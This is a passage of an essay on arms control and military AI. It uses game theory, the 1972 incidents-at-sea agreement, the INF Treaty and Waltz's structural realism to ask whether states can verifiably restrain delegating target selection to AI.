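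Players in the repeated game punish cheating forever, so they also punish anything they mistake for cheating. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a malfunctioning drone crosses a border and the other side takes it for an attack. Cooperation would then last twenty years on average, even if both governments were honest. If a telephone call could resolve four in five of these incidents, cooperation would last a hundred. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, and their officers met every year to discuss violations, although both navies went on building warships.

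A channel of this kind does little about deliberate cheating, since a government that has secretly let its drones choose targets won't report it. The incentive to delegate therefore stays roughly the same. At the end of June 2026 Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, proposed something closer to a limit. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Geiss considered a global convention unrealistic for now but wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. The scientists would need to choose thresholds that outsiders can observe, such as a test flight by a large swarm, because otherwise neither government could tell whether the other had crossed one.

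Waltz held that only a structural change can cure a strong structural effect. None of these measures creates an authority above states, so by his definition they are promises within the old structure. The INF Treaty was also such a promise, yet two hostile governments destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Waltz's own example of Sunday trading suggests how this can happen. Fifty shops scattered across a city may need a law to make them all close on Sundays, but two shops on opposite sides of a street can manage without one, because each owner can see whether the other is open and can respond by opening the following week.

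Waltz might answer that the missiles were easy to give up because both countries had thousands of other warheads that could reach the same targets. That is largely true, so the treaty didn't test how much restraint inspection can support when states need the weapon. But the treaty still weakens premise 6. If "these conditions" means anarchy, the premise is true but doesn't show that states must automate, because two states under anarchy can still make restraint rational. If it means the rewards for delegating and the chance of being caught, states have changed both before, but for weapons that inspectors could find. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could find AI that chooses targets.
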